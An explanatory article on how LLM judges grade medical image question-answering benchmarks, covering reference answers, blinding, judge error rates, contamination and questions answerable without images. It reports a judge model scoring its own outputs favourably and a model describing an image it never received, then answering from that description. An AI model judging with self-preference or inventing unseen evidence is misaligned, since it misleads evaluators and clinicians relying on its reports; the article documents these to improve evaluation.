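# Hiding reference answers from graders in medical AI benchmarks: leakage, grading bias and the making of gold labels

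## What are a reference answer and a grader in a medical image benchmark?

A medical image benchmark is a fixed collection of medical images with questions about them. Researchers use it to compare how well AI models read X-rays, scans and microscope slides. Most of these models are vision-language models, which take in an image and text and reply in text. The task is called visual question answering (VQA). Each question comes with a reference answer, or gold answer, which counts as correct. The model produces a candidate answer, and a grader decides whether it is correct. The benchmark score is the share of candidate answers the grader marks correct.

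The grader used to be a person or a few lines of code that compared two strings. Now it is usually another language model, known as a judge. Evaluators decide which text and images to give the judge, including whether to give it the reference answer. Most do, which makes the grading reference-aware. Some withhold it to protect the answer key or to keep the judge's assessment independent, which makes the grading reference-free.

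### One item from start to finish

A benchmark might include a chest radiograph (X-ray) from a patient with air trapped between the right lung and the chest wall (a pneumothorax). The question is "What abnormality does this radiograph show?" and the reference answer, written by a radiologist, is "right-sided pneumothorax". The side matters because doctors sometimes treat the condition by putting a drain through the chest wall.

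The model under test receives the image and the question. Suppose four models give four different answers:

- "pneumothorax", which names the disease but not the side;
- "left pneumothorax", which puts it on the wrong side;
- "air in the right pleural space", which is the same finding in other words (the pleural space is the gap between lung and chest wall);
- "small right apical pneumothorax", which is correct and more precise than the reference, since the air in this image does sit at the top, or apex, of the lung.

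Each answer then goes to the grader. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a study of how LLM judges fail on question answering, writes the standard arrangement as *v* = LLM(*q*, *r*, *c*), where the grader takes a question, a reference and a candidate answer and returns a verdict. The score is the average verdict over all questions. A grader that accepts two of the four answers above gives the models that wrote them an average score of 50%.

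Some benchmarks use more detailed grading than a single yes-or-no judgment. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday images and videos, pairs each reference answer with a list of criteria, called a rubric, and an answer must meet all of them. A rubric for the radiograph might require the answer to name a pneumothorax and to place it on the right. The answer "pneumothorax" would meet only the first criterion, so it would fail. *LoMeVQA* (2026), a benchmark on how a patient's images change over time, instead has its judge give a mark from 0 to 10, with a heavy penalty for getting the direction of change backwards.

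### Scoring the four answers

Exact matching, the oldest method, ignores capitals and punctuation and checks whether the two strings are identical. All four candidates fail, and "right pneumothorax" would too, although no clinician would mark it wrong.

Exact matching can greatly understate a model's accuracy. *SMMILE* (Rabow, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on image questions collected from eleven medical experts. Without worked examples to imitate, every model scored below 3.65% by exact match. In the same setting, a judge gave GPT-4o 32.56% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37.18%, and clinicians who marked the answers by hand gave them 33.33% and 39.19%. The judge was therefore off by a point or two, and exact matching by about thirty.

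Giving partial credit for shared words does not fix string matching. The usual formula, token F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. If "right-sided" counts as two words, "left pneumothorax" scores 2/5, or 0.40, while the correct paraphrase scores 2/9, or 0.22. The dangerous answer scores higher because it reuses the word "pneumothorax".

Multiple choice avoids the wording problem by having the model pick a letter. It cannot score the four free-text answers, so the benchmark has to ask the question again with options, and the result then depends on which wrong options its makers chose. If both "right-sided pneumothorax" and "left-sided pneumothorax" are on the list, the model that reported a left pneumothorax will probably choose wrongly, and the model that never mentioned a side has to pick one. If the alternatives are pneumonia, pleural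 effusion and no abnormality, all four models can pick the right letter, including the one that named the wrong lung. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of CT and MRI images, draws the wrong options for disease questions from other plausible diseases of the same body region. That rule is sensible, but it would not catch a mistake about sides.

Options also make the task easier. On that benchmark InternVL3.5-14B, a general-purpose model, identified the disease in 47.1% of multiple-choice questions and in 11.7% of open ones. Guessing among four options accounts for some of the gap, since it yields 25% by itself. Evaluations of medical question answering more broadly point the same way:

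- *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a fall of 31.3 percentage points when the options disappear, over 2,576 text questions.
- *ROUNDS* (2026) reports average diagnostic accuracy of 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On one dermatology set the drop was from 79.7% to 44.3%.

A model can choose the correct option for an image and still misdiagnose it in a written report, as one case in *MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows. Given a CT slice and eight options, the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision correctly chose cirrhosis. Asked for a written report on the same slice, it proposed Budd-Chiari syndrome, a different liver disease.

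Benchmark makers who want to know what a model would tell a doctor need open questions, and open questions need a grader that can handle paraphrase. This is the main reason language model judges took over grading. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) supports this change. It found that having a language model compare free-text answers with a reference agreed more closely with human grading and verified answers than multiple choice or a judge without a reference did.

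A judge with the reference should reject "left pneumothorax" and accept the paraphrase, but how it treats the other two answers depends on its instructions. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), the judge must decide whether prediction and ground truth are "semantically equivalent". Read strictly, that rules out both "pneumothorax", which contains less than the reference, and "small right apical pneumothorax", which contains more. Butsanets and colleagues use a looser prompt. It allows a similar meaning, and its worked example accepts "right frontal lobe" where the standard answer is just "right", so "small right apical pneumothorax" should pass. In *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark of medical dialogues, the judge must give 0 to an answer "incomplete enough to be wrong", but it has to decide whether a pneumothorax without a side is that incomplete.

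| Candidate | Exact match | Token F1 | Multiple choice | Judge with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pneumothorax" | wrong | 0.50 | depends on the options | depends on the prompt |
| "left pneumothorax" | wrong | 0.40 | wrong if the left side is an option, otherwise probably right | wrong |
| "air in the right pleural space" | wrong | 0.22 | right | right |
| "small right apical pneumothorax" | wrong | 0.57 | right | right under a loose prompt, wrong under a strict one |

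The last column describes what the instructions call for, but real judges differ, sometimes by a lot. *Masking Is Not Enough* (Shrestha, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran four medical models on three VQA datasets and scored the same answers in several ways. Exact match gave 6.72%, with three of the four models scoring zero. A judge built on Llama 3.1 gave 60.50%, and one built on Mistral 7B gave 45.34%. The 15-point difference between the two judges is larger than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard.

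### What the judge receives

A judge can receive the question, the image, the candidate answer and the reference answer. It always needs the candidate answer, but evaluators vary which of the other three they include.

The most common grader among the benchmarks above is text-only and reference-aware, meaning it sees the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer, but not the image. Butsanets and colleagues use this setup, as do *LoMeVQA* and *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. Rabow and colleagues describe a grader that sees only the candidate and the reference. Guo and colleagues also leave out the image, but add their rubric.

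A text-only judge compares two short pieces of text without seeing the radiograph, which is much easier than reading the image and can be done by a cheap model. But the reference is then the judge's only evidence about the patient. The judge cannot tell whether the pneumothorax really is small and apical, and if the radiologist wrote "right" by mistake for "left", it will mark the correct answer wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) makes the general point that judges with only a reference inherit the gaps in it.

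One remedy is to give the judge more text. *Teach-to-Reason* (2026) gives its judge the radiology report along with the question, the reference and the candidate answer. The judge is instructed to rely mainly on the report and to use the reference to identify what the question requires. If the report mentioned a small apical pneumothorax, the judge could use that to grade the fourth answer. For final results, a stronger judge model grades each answer five times with the same prompt, and the majority grade is used.

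Another remedy is a judge that can take images. Yang and colleagues ran one, the medical vision-language model Lingshu-32B, in two conditions. It received the image, the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer in the first, and everything except the reference in the second, where it had to work out from the image whether the candidate was right. Average scores for question answering were 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale without the reference, which fits the idea that a judge is more likely to accept plausible wrong answers when it has no reference to check them against.

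That leaves a judge with only the question and the candidate answer. It can assess whether an answer is plausible, but a radiologist might write any of the four pneumothorax answers, and nothing in the text indicates whether the right or left side is correct.

### From whom the reference can be hidden

"Hiding the reference answer" can refer to three different parties.

The first is the model under test. Nobody disputes that the reference should be hidden from it, since it could otherwise copy the answer. Multiple choice is a partial exception, because the model sees the reference mixed in with wrong options.

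A grader can assess an answer with the reference (reference-aware grading) or without it (reference-free grading), in which case it needs some other basis for its verdict. This choice is independent of what the model under test receives. A benchmark can keep its answer key off the internet and still give each reference to the grader. Hiding the reference from the grader, in turn, does little to address leakage if the model's training data already contained it.

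Experts also write or check the labels. A second radiologist who reads the film without knowing the existing label gives an independent opinion. Seeing a label such as "right-sided pneumothorax" first may make it hard to see anything else, which is known as anchoring. Experts who check a judge need a different kind of blinding. Butsanets and colleagues recruited two reviewers who saw the question, the reference and the response, but did not know which model had written the response or what the judge had decided.

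### Measuring the grader

To test a judge, researchers have experts mark a sample of candidate answers and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* gives the full counts for three judges on 125 answers, of which an expert accepted 77 and rejected 48.

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. GPT-5 accepted 2 of the 48 wrong answers (4%), and Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, accepted 12 (25%).

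The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The two judges rank in the opposite order on this measure. GPT-5 rejected 34 of the 77 correct answers (44%), while Qwen3-30B rejected 3 (4%). Many of GPT-5's rejections were pedantic, such as rejecting "no disease" when the reference answer was "none".

These rates are not good estimates for ordinary use. Of the original 500 answers, the sample included all 55 on which the three judges disagreed but left out 375 that all three had rejected. If those 375 were wrong, including them would lower Qwen3-30B's false acceptance rate from 25% to under 3%.

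*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues against combining both kinds of error into plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the expert's. On a test where 80 of 100 answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything is 80% accurate but useless. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's success rates on correct and wrong answers, so the same judge gets (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, no better than random guessing. On the 125 answers above, GPT-5 gets (55.8% + 95.8%)/2, about 76%, and Qwen3-30B gets (96.1% + 75.0%)/2, about 86%.

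Collot and colleagues also show that if a judge has the same error rates for two models, the measured gap between them equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate). On the counts above, a true lead of 10 points would shrink to about 5 under GPT-5 and 7 under Qwen3-30B. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* treats false rejections as the milder fault because they make the evaluation more conservative. That is true for a single model's score, but it understates the problem for a ranking, because a judge that rejects nearly half the correct answers also removes much of the measured difference between the models.

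The last measure is Cohen's kappa, which is common in medicine for comparing two human readers. It corrects the observed agreement *p*ₒ for the agreement *p*ₑ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says yes: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Qwen3-30B agreed with the expert on 110 of the 125 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.88. It accepted 86 answers and the expert accepted 77, which makes *p*ₑ about 0.54 and kappa about 0.74.

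Butsanets and colleagues report a similar value, 0.72, with 90.6% raw agreement between judge and humans over 380 answers. The judge agreed with each reviewer about 94% of the time on questions about anatomy, but on questions about disease, such as the pneumothorax item, it agreed with one reviewer 81% of the time and with the other 77%.

Kappa also depends on how hard the benchmark is. A judge that grades 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong answers accurately has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are correct. The same judge has a kappa of 0.59 if only one in ten is correct. Most models get fewer than one in five of the open disease questions in *RadImageNet-VQA* right, so a modest kappa on a benchmark like that may reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the quality of the judge.

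## Why do some evaluations hide the reference answer from the grader?

Evaluators withhold the reference answer from a judge for five reasons. They may want to keep the answer key private, to get a verdict that does not depend on the key, or to allow for good answers that the key does not contain. They may be testing whether a model can check answers in a clinic, where there is no key, or they may have no key they trust. Hiding the reference serves some of these aims much better than others, and in several cases a different measure achieves the same aim without making the judge guess.

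### Keeping the key private

Withholding reference answers from the judge avoids sending the answer key to another company. A reference-aware judge receives one reference answer with each call, so if it runs on another company's servers, the whole key will have passed through them, with the questions, by the end of the benchmark. Copies may also remain in logs at both ends.

Data rules sometimes restrict what evaluators can send to a grader. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) measured how often language models give overconfident clinical answers. Afrasyab originally considered using cases from MIMIC-CDM, a dataset of hospital records, but chose public cases because the rules for MIMIC data forbid sending it to external services. Removing the diagnoses from the judge's prompt would not have solved this,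 because the rules also cover the case descriptions. Running the judge on the evaluator's own machines would have solved it, and the evaluator could then have included the reference answer in the prompt.

Evaluators can also rely on a contract. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) sent 178 real user requests, including attachments, to outside providers' models through connections configured to retain no data. This works as long as the providers keep their promises. Privacy is therefore a good reason to control where the judge runs and what it logs, but a weaker reason to withhold the reference from it.

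### Blinding in studies of medical tests

The argument for an independent verdict comes from blinding, an older practice in medicine. To find out how accurate a new test (the index test) is, researchers compare its result for each patient with that of the reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether the patient has the condition. Whoever reads either result should not know the other.

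Knowing the result of one test can influence how someone reads another, which is called review bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study that compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins after an injection of dye. The study did not report that the people reading the venograms were unaware of the ultrasound results. A reader who knows that the ultrasound suggested a clot may search the venogram harder and report something faint. The two tests then agree more often than they should, and the ultrasound looks more accurate than it is. The same bias can occur when the person reading the ultrasound already knows the venogram result.

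Incorporation bias arises when the index test is part of the reference standard. The same article describes a study of X-rays and CT for detecting faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The reference standard was the clinical decision to operate on the shunt. Doctors normally look at the scans before deciding, so the study was partly comparing the scans with themselves.

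Two sets of guidance address these problems. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that accuracy studies should report. Items 13a and 13b cover whether the readers of each test had access to the results of the other. Because STARD is a reporting checklist, a study can comply without blinding anyone, provided it discloses the lack of blinding.

*QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011) is a tool for judging how biased a study is likely to be. Reviewers ask both blinding questions about each study, and a "no" to either signals possible bias. But the risk depends on how subjective the reading is and on the order of the tests. If the readers always interpret the index test before the reference standard, reviewers can answer "yes" for the index test. If the index test is objective, they may omit the question. The successor, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026,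 according to the University of Bristol.

Blinding can also make the reference diagnosis less accurate. For Crohn's disease in the small bowel, no single test is good enough to be the reference standard, so *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, relies on a panel of experts. If the panel sees the scans under study, the scans may seem more accurate than they are, but without them the panel may have too little information and get the diagnosis wrong. The panel could form an opinion without the scans and then reconsider with them, but the trial's designers thought this would take too much time and staff.

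### Where the judge fits in

A medical image benchmark resembles a diagnostic accuracy study, with the model as the index test and the radiologist's label as the reference standard. Both blinding rules therefore apply. The model should not have access to the label, and the radiologist should write the label without seeing the model's answer.

The work of a judge that compares two texts is closer to item 23 of STARD, the cross-tabulation, than to either of these jobs. The cross-tabulation counts the patients who were positive on both tests, on only one or on neither, so whoever fills it in has to see both sets of results. Similarly, a text-only judge that can't see the reference answer "right-sided pneumothorax" has nothing to compare "left pneumothorax" with.

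The match is not exact, because counting positives and negatives takes no discretion, while a judge has to decide whether "pneumothorax" without a side is close enough. That decision is subjective, so review bias can affect it. *QUADAS-2* also has reviewers ask whether the researchers fixed the threshold for a positive result in advance, since choosing it afterwards tends to make the test look more accurate than it is. This suggests a better remedy than hiding the reference, which would be to decide, before anyone looks at the models' answers, how close an answer must be.

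The analogy works better for a judge that is given the image. Without the reference answer, such a judge has to rely on its own reading of the radiograph, which in effect becomes the reference standard. Withholding the reference answer provides only half of the blinding that medicine requires, because the judge still sees the candidate answer, like the venogram reader who knows the ultrasound result. A candidate answer of "left pneumothorax" may make the judge more likely to report one on the left. To follow the medical rule, the judge would have to record its own reading before seeing the candidate answer. It should also be a different model from the one under test, or the index test becomes part of the reference standard.

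| Role in a diagnostic study | Counterpart in a benchmark | What to hide from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of the index test | Model under test | The reference answer |
| Reader of the reference standard | Expert who writes the label | The models' answers |
| Reader of the reference standard | Judge that reads the image without the key | The candidate answer, until the judge has recorded its own reading |
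| Person who cross-tabulates the results | Judge that compares two texts | Neither answer |

In *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 104 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. For comparison, a radiologist with seven years of experience answered the same questions twice, first unaided and then with articles retrieved from a radiology reference site. The radiologist got 53 right (51%) in the first round and 71 right (68%) in the second, and had no access to the reference answers at any point before the manuscript was submitted. Seeing the answers between rounds could have raised the second score even if the radiologist hadn't read the articles.

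The automated grader in that study, Mistral Large, did receive the correct answer along with each response. It only had to check whether the response contained that answer, and when the researchers reviewed a subset of the models' outputs by hand, they agreed with the grader every time. The radiologist got about half the questions right, which suggests that even a specialist would struggle to grade the responses without the correct answers.

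### Allowing for several good answers

Some medical questions have more than one acceptable answer. For a small pneumothorax, one doctor might wait and repeat the X-ray, while another might draw off the air with a needle. If the reference answer includes only one of these, a strict grader will mark the other wrong.

Withholding the reference removes that error, but the judge must then rely on its own medical knowledge of what counts as good treatment, so a bad answer that sounds plausible may also pass. A fuller answer key is usually better. Experts can list several accepted answers, or they can write down what any good answer must contain, which gives the judge a key without a single reference answer. Brueckner and colleagues cite HealthBench, whose judge grades 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, or about ten per conversation.

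Many questions about medical images have only one right answer. If the question is which side a pneumothorax is on, for example, a judge gains nothing by considering other answers.

### Testing whether a model can check answers

In a hospital, a model that checks another model's reading of a radiograph before the reading reaches a doctor has no reference answer, so a realistic test of that ability has to withhold it. This is probably the soundest of the five reasons, because no other design measures the same ability. The experimenters still need a reference answer to find out whether the checker was right.

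Afrasyab described a test of a judge in the terms of a diagnostic study, with the judge as the index test and a panel of three physicians as the reference standard. Four models answered clinical questions, many of which lacked important information. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, used a rubric to flag answers that committed to a diagnosis or treatment without enough evidence. The physicians then rated a sample of the answers. They saw only the case and the response, and did not know which model had written the response, which prompt the model had received or how either of the study's two judges had labelled the response.

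Afrasyab used the judge's labels to choose the first two sets of responses, which contained too few unsafe answers to show how many the judge missed. Afrasyab therefore assembled a third set of 72 responses without using any judge's labels. The physicians could assess 66 of these, and a majority of them called 6 unsafe. The judge flagged all 6, a sensitivity of 1.00, but it also flagged about 27 of the 60 safe ones, a specificity of 0.55. Six cases are too few to establish that the judge rarely misses unsafe answers (the 95% interval for sensitivity starts at 0.61). The false alarms are better established. In another set of 120 responses, the judge called 44% unsafe and the physicians 6.7%.

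Blinding did not guarantee careful reading, either. One physician rated 87.8% of a set of 90 responses unsafe, after rating only 5.8% of a different set unsafe, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. Afrasyab excluded that rating sheet. The blinding was probably incomplete too, because one of the prompts told models to use headings such as "evidence missing", and a physician could have recognised the layout.

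A test like this measures the judge, and the judge's verdicts are a poor guide to the models' absolute performance. When GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers, a more cautious prompt appeared to cut the rate of unsafe ones by 24.7 percentage points, compared with 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. Evaluators who want to know how often a model is right should use an answer key if they have one.

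### Having no key to trust

Some evaluations give the grader no reference answer because none exists. This was true of the user requests that Brueckner and colleagues collected from a scientific AI service. Three judges scored 1,602 attempts by nine models from 0 to 10, where 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order but disagreed about how good they were. Two judges scored two models above 8, and the third scored none that high. The disagreement was largest on scientific accuracy, where two judges differed by 1.47 points on average, compared with 0.59 for communication. An answer key would have helped to settle the accuracy scores. No human scored the attempts, so there is no way to tell which judge used the scale correctly.

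Medical image benchmarks usually have an answer key, but it may contain mistakes. Diagnostic studies have the same problem. The background document for *QUADAS-2* points out that estimates of accuracy assume a perfect reference standard, so every disagreement counts as an error by the test being evaluated. But hiding a flawed key only helps if the grader reads the images more accurately than the people who wrote the key. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong and the grader misread 20% of the images, hiding the key would replace a small source of error with a larger one.

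Whether a key is good enough also depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for finding inflammation at the roots of teeth, distinguishes whether the reference is independent of the image under test, whether it is accurate, and whether it captures the condition the model is meant to detect. An expert's marks on a dental X-ray are an adequate reference for whether a model finds the same dark patches as the expert, but establishing whether the tooth is diseased takes evidence from outside the image. Independent evidence has its own errors, since even a blinded reading of a 3D dental scan detects only about 90% of the disease that tissue examination finds. Benchmark makers can use a better reference or narrow their claim. Hiding the key from the grader does neither, because the grader would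 be looking at the same X-ray.

### Hiding which model wrote the answer

Evaluators can also hide the name of the model that produced an answer, as Butsanets and colleagues did for their two reviewers. Unlike hiding the reference, this form of blinding takes away no evidence that would help a judge decide whether the answer is correct.

Brueckner and colleagues tried to hide the models' identities by disguising folder names, deleting mentions of models and companies from the text, and withholding the cost per token, which can reveal the vendor. Two of their three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models tested, so the researchers could check for self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor its own output.

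At first sight GPT-5.6 Sol looks modest. It gave its own work an average of 7.90, while the other two judges gave that work 8.01 and 8.20. But it was much harsher on everyone else. The researchers' measure allows for this:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's average for the other models) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' average for the other models)

GPT-5.6 Sol scored itself about 2.85 points above the other eight models, while the other judges scored it about 2.02 points above them, a self-preference of 0.83 points. Grok 4.5's self-preference was only 0.11. The top two models on the leaderboard were 0.42 points apart, and Claude Opus 5 would have come first without GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

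Deleting model names leaves the writing style intact, and a judge may respond to that style even when it has no other clue to the author. Excluding the models under test from the judging panel is more reliable. Giving the judge a reference answer may also help. Wind and colleagues, citing earlier research, argue that self-preference shrinks when questions have verifiable answers. A judge that has to look for "right-sided pneumothorax" in a response has less opportunity to reward a familiar style.

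## How do answers leak, and which leaks does hiding them from the grader stop?

Hiding the reference answer from the judge can stop a leak only if the leak passes through the judge, and most leaks do not. In an ordinary benchmark run, the judge receives each answer after the model has written it and nothing goes back to the model, so the reference cannot leak this way. It can leak through the judge only if someone returns the judge's output to the model, or keeps the judge's input and later trains a model on it.

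| Route | Does hiding the reference from the judge stop it? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contained the test items | No, except for copies that come from the judge's own logs | Test items that nobody has published |
| The question or the options give the answer away | No | Removing or rewriting those questions |
| The judge's written explanation goes back to the model | Partly, since the judge can still work out the answer and describe it | Keeping explanations from the model, or checking them first |
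| The judge's verdicts go back to the model | No, if the verdicts are accurate | Allowing one attempt per question |
| Verdicts on test questions serve as training reward | No, if the verdicts are accurate | Training on other questions |
| The key or the grading code is within an agent's reach | Only if the judge's prompt was the exposed copy | Grading on a separate machine |

### Test items in the training data

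A model trained on the pneumothorax question may reproduce "right-sided pneumothorax" from memory. This is contamination, and medical benchmarks are prone to it because many reuse public material. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) points out that VQA-RAD, a widely used set of radiology questions, draws on MedPix, a free online database of medical cases. A model could have been trained on a MedPix image and its diagnosis without being trained on the benchmark itself.

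Withholding the reference from the judge cannot undo this. At most, it keeps new copies of the reference out of the provider's logs, which the provider might later train on. But the logs would still hold the question, the candidate answer and the verdict, which together reveal the correct answer whenever the judge rightly accepts a candidate.

Contamination is hard to detect from outside. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro without the images and found that it did better on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. The name contains no medical information, so the model must have associated it with something from training. That could be the test items themselves or just the kind of answer that tends to be right in that dataset.

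Using recent questions makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models on the January 2026 Spanish examinations for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly. The researchers did not rule out contamination, because the models may have trained on earlier questions about the same concepts.

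### Questions that models can answer without the image

A question's wording or its answer options can reveal the answer. If a benchmark asks which side a pneumothorax is on only when there is one, the question reveals the diagnosis. In the Spanish examinations, always choosing the longest of the four options would have been right 34.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But García-Hidalgo and colleagues found no clear sign that the models exploited this. The models did no better when surface cues such as length pointed to the right option, once the analysis allowed for how hard human candidates found each question.

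The usual test for this kind of leak is to remove the image and measure how much accuracy remains. Asadi and colleagues ran such a test on ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 100,000 questions from the benchmark's public training set, with all the images removed. On the held-out test set, the model outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

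The model had learned which answers tend to go with which wording, and the test questions followed the same patterns as the training questions. It is unlikely to have memorised test items, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA. Keeping the test set private did not stop the model from using these patterns, and neither would withholding the key from a judge.

Models without that special training also did well. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, and the medical ones were towards the top.

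These ratios overstate the problem because they don't account for guessing. The VQA-RAD questions in the study are all yes-or-no, so guessing gets about half of them right. A model that scored 75% with the images would keep two thirds of its accuracy without them by guessing alone. Guessing explains less of the results on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions with five options each, because it would get only 20% right. GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 65.5% with them. Gemini-3-Pro relied on the images more, scoring 38% without them and 77.8% with them.

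Results also depend on how the evaluator removes the image. When evaluators told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. When they did not mention the missing image, the model often described an image anyway and answered from that description. Benchmark makers who screen out weak questions by asking a model to guess will therefore miss some.

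García-Hidalgo and colleagues report a smaller result of this kind, from 12 configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude models. In the nursing and pharmacy examinations, their software sent the models only the text, yet the models answered 71.2% of the image questions correctly, compared with 95.1% of the other questions. In the medical examination, where the models received the images, the figures were 89.9% and 96.6%. The gap between 71.2% and 89.9% is not a good estimate of what the images contribute, because each figure comes from 24 questions and the examinations differ. A high score without the image is not necessarily a fault in an examination question, because the text may be meant to describe most of the case, but it is a problem if someone cites the score as evidence that the model can read images.

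### Filtering out those questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for benchmarks that already exist:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and remove whatever it gets right as well.
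4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

They applied it, without the optional third step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. It removed 77.0% of MicroVQA (microscope images), 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro (university subjects). The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

Some of those removals are due to luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, even if none could be answered without the image. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so the true share is probably lower, but the filter still discards some good questions.

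B-Clean also biases the set of questions that remains. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, which is worse than choosing at random. This is probably because the filter keeps only the questions that the models guessed wrong from the text, so a model that still relies on the text will do worse than chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of a model that was not part of the filtering. B-Clean compares a fixed set of models, so adding a model means running it again.

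### Swapping the image

Removing the image shows what a model answers without it, but doesn't fully show whether the model uses an image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested image use more directly in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs.

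MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the questions, scored 55.3%. Two systems that also received the radiographs scored lower, at 47.9% and 46.6%, and the best scored 68.8%. But the text-only score is only 3.3 points above the 52.0% that answering "No" every time would have scored. Much of it also came from one block of 452 questions in which the finding was always present. MedGemma-27B-text answers "Yes" to nearly every question, so it got 91.8% of that block right, compared with the 100% that always answering "Yes" would have got.

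The swap test keeps the question the same but replaces the radiograph with another patient's. Suppose a model has correctly answered yes to "Is there a pneumothorax?" Its answer should stay yes if the new patient also has one and change to no otherwise. The researchers took the share of correct answers that changed when the new image had the opposite label and subtracted the share that changed when it had the same label, so a model that ignores the image scores 0.

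Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the label was the opposite and 25.7% when it was the same, a difference of 22.7 points. For Mistral-Small-4-119B the shares were 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers hardly depended on the finding in the image. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question regardless of what the radiograph showed.

Four systems passed the test, meaning that their answers clearly depended on the finding, but they still repeated 40–52% of their originally correct answers after the right answer had reversed. A system that processes the new radiograph but misreads it may also repeat its old answer, so these repeats don't all come from ignoring the image. The systems were weak readers, scoring 50–73% on a balanced set of 200 cases on which two radiologists scored 86% and 82%.

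The study also shows that removing the image can be a misleading test of whether a model uses it. Without a radiograph, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B reproduced 64.3% of its correct answers. Both models use the image when they have one, according to the swap test, so a high score without it may only mean that a model's default answer is often right.

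The researchers ran a finer test on the 452 questions for which a radiologist had marked the relevant region. When they blacked out that region, the three multimodal systems that passed the swap test changed 17.5–33.5% of their correct answers. Blacking out an area of the same size in a corner changed only 3–10%. The marked region therefore affected these systems' answers, although most of their correct answers stayed the same without it.

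### What private hospital data can rule out

A hospital can write questions from records that have never been online. *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn private radiology reports on cancer patients into multiple-choice questions. The reports covered CT and MRI of the liver, CT of the lung and MRI of the brain. They stayed within the institution's own secure arrangements, so the models under test could not have memorised them or the questions. The brain images, however, come from a public collection.

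Liu and colleagues then ran two of their six models without the images, on 2,000 questions of each type per dataset. The results varied a lot by organ. On liver CT questions written from the report text, GPT-5 fell from 40.6% to 15.9%. On the equivalent lung CT questions, where guessing would yield about 31%, it rose from 66.2% to 68.8%. The gain is too small to suggest that the images did harm, but they evidently did not help GPT-5. The medical model MedGemma-27B lost 3.4 points on the same lung questions.

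The liver accuracy of 15.9% is about half what guessing would yield, so part of the drop may come from a bad default answer when the image is missing.

Liu and colleagues attribute the lung result to GPT-5's familiarity with public chest CT data. Radiologists everywhere describe lung scans in similar terms, so a model trained on thousands of public reports can often predict what a private one contains. But a language model wrote the wrong answer options and may have made them easy to spot. Liu and colleagues consider this less important because removing the image had very different effects across datasets, even though the options were written the same way. This assumes the options were equally good for livers and lungs, which the researchers did not test.

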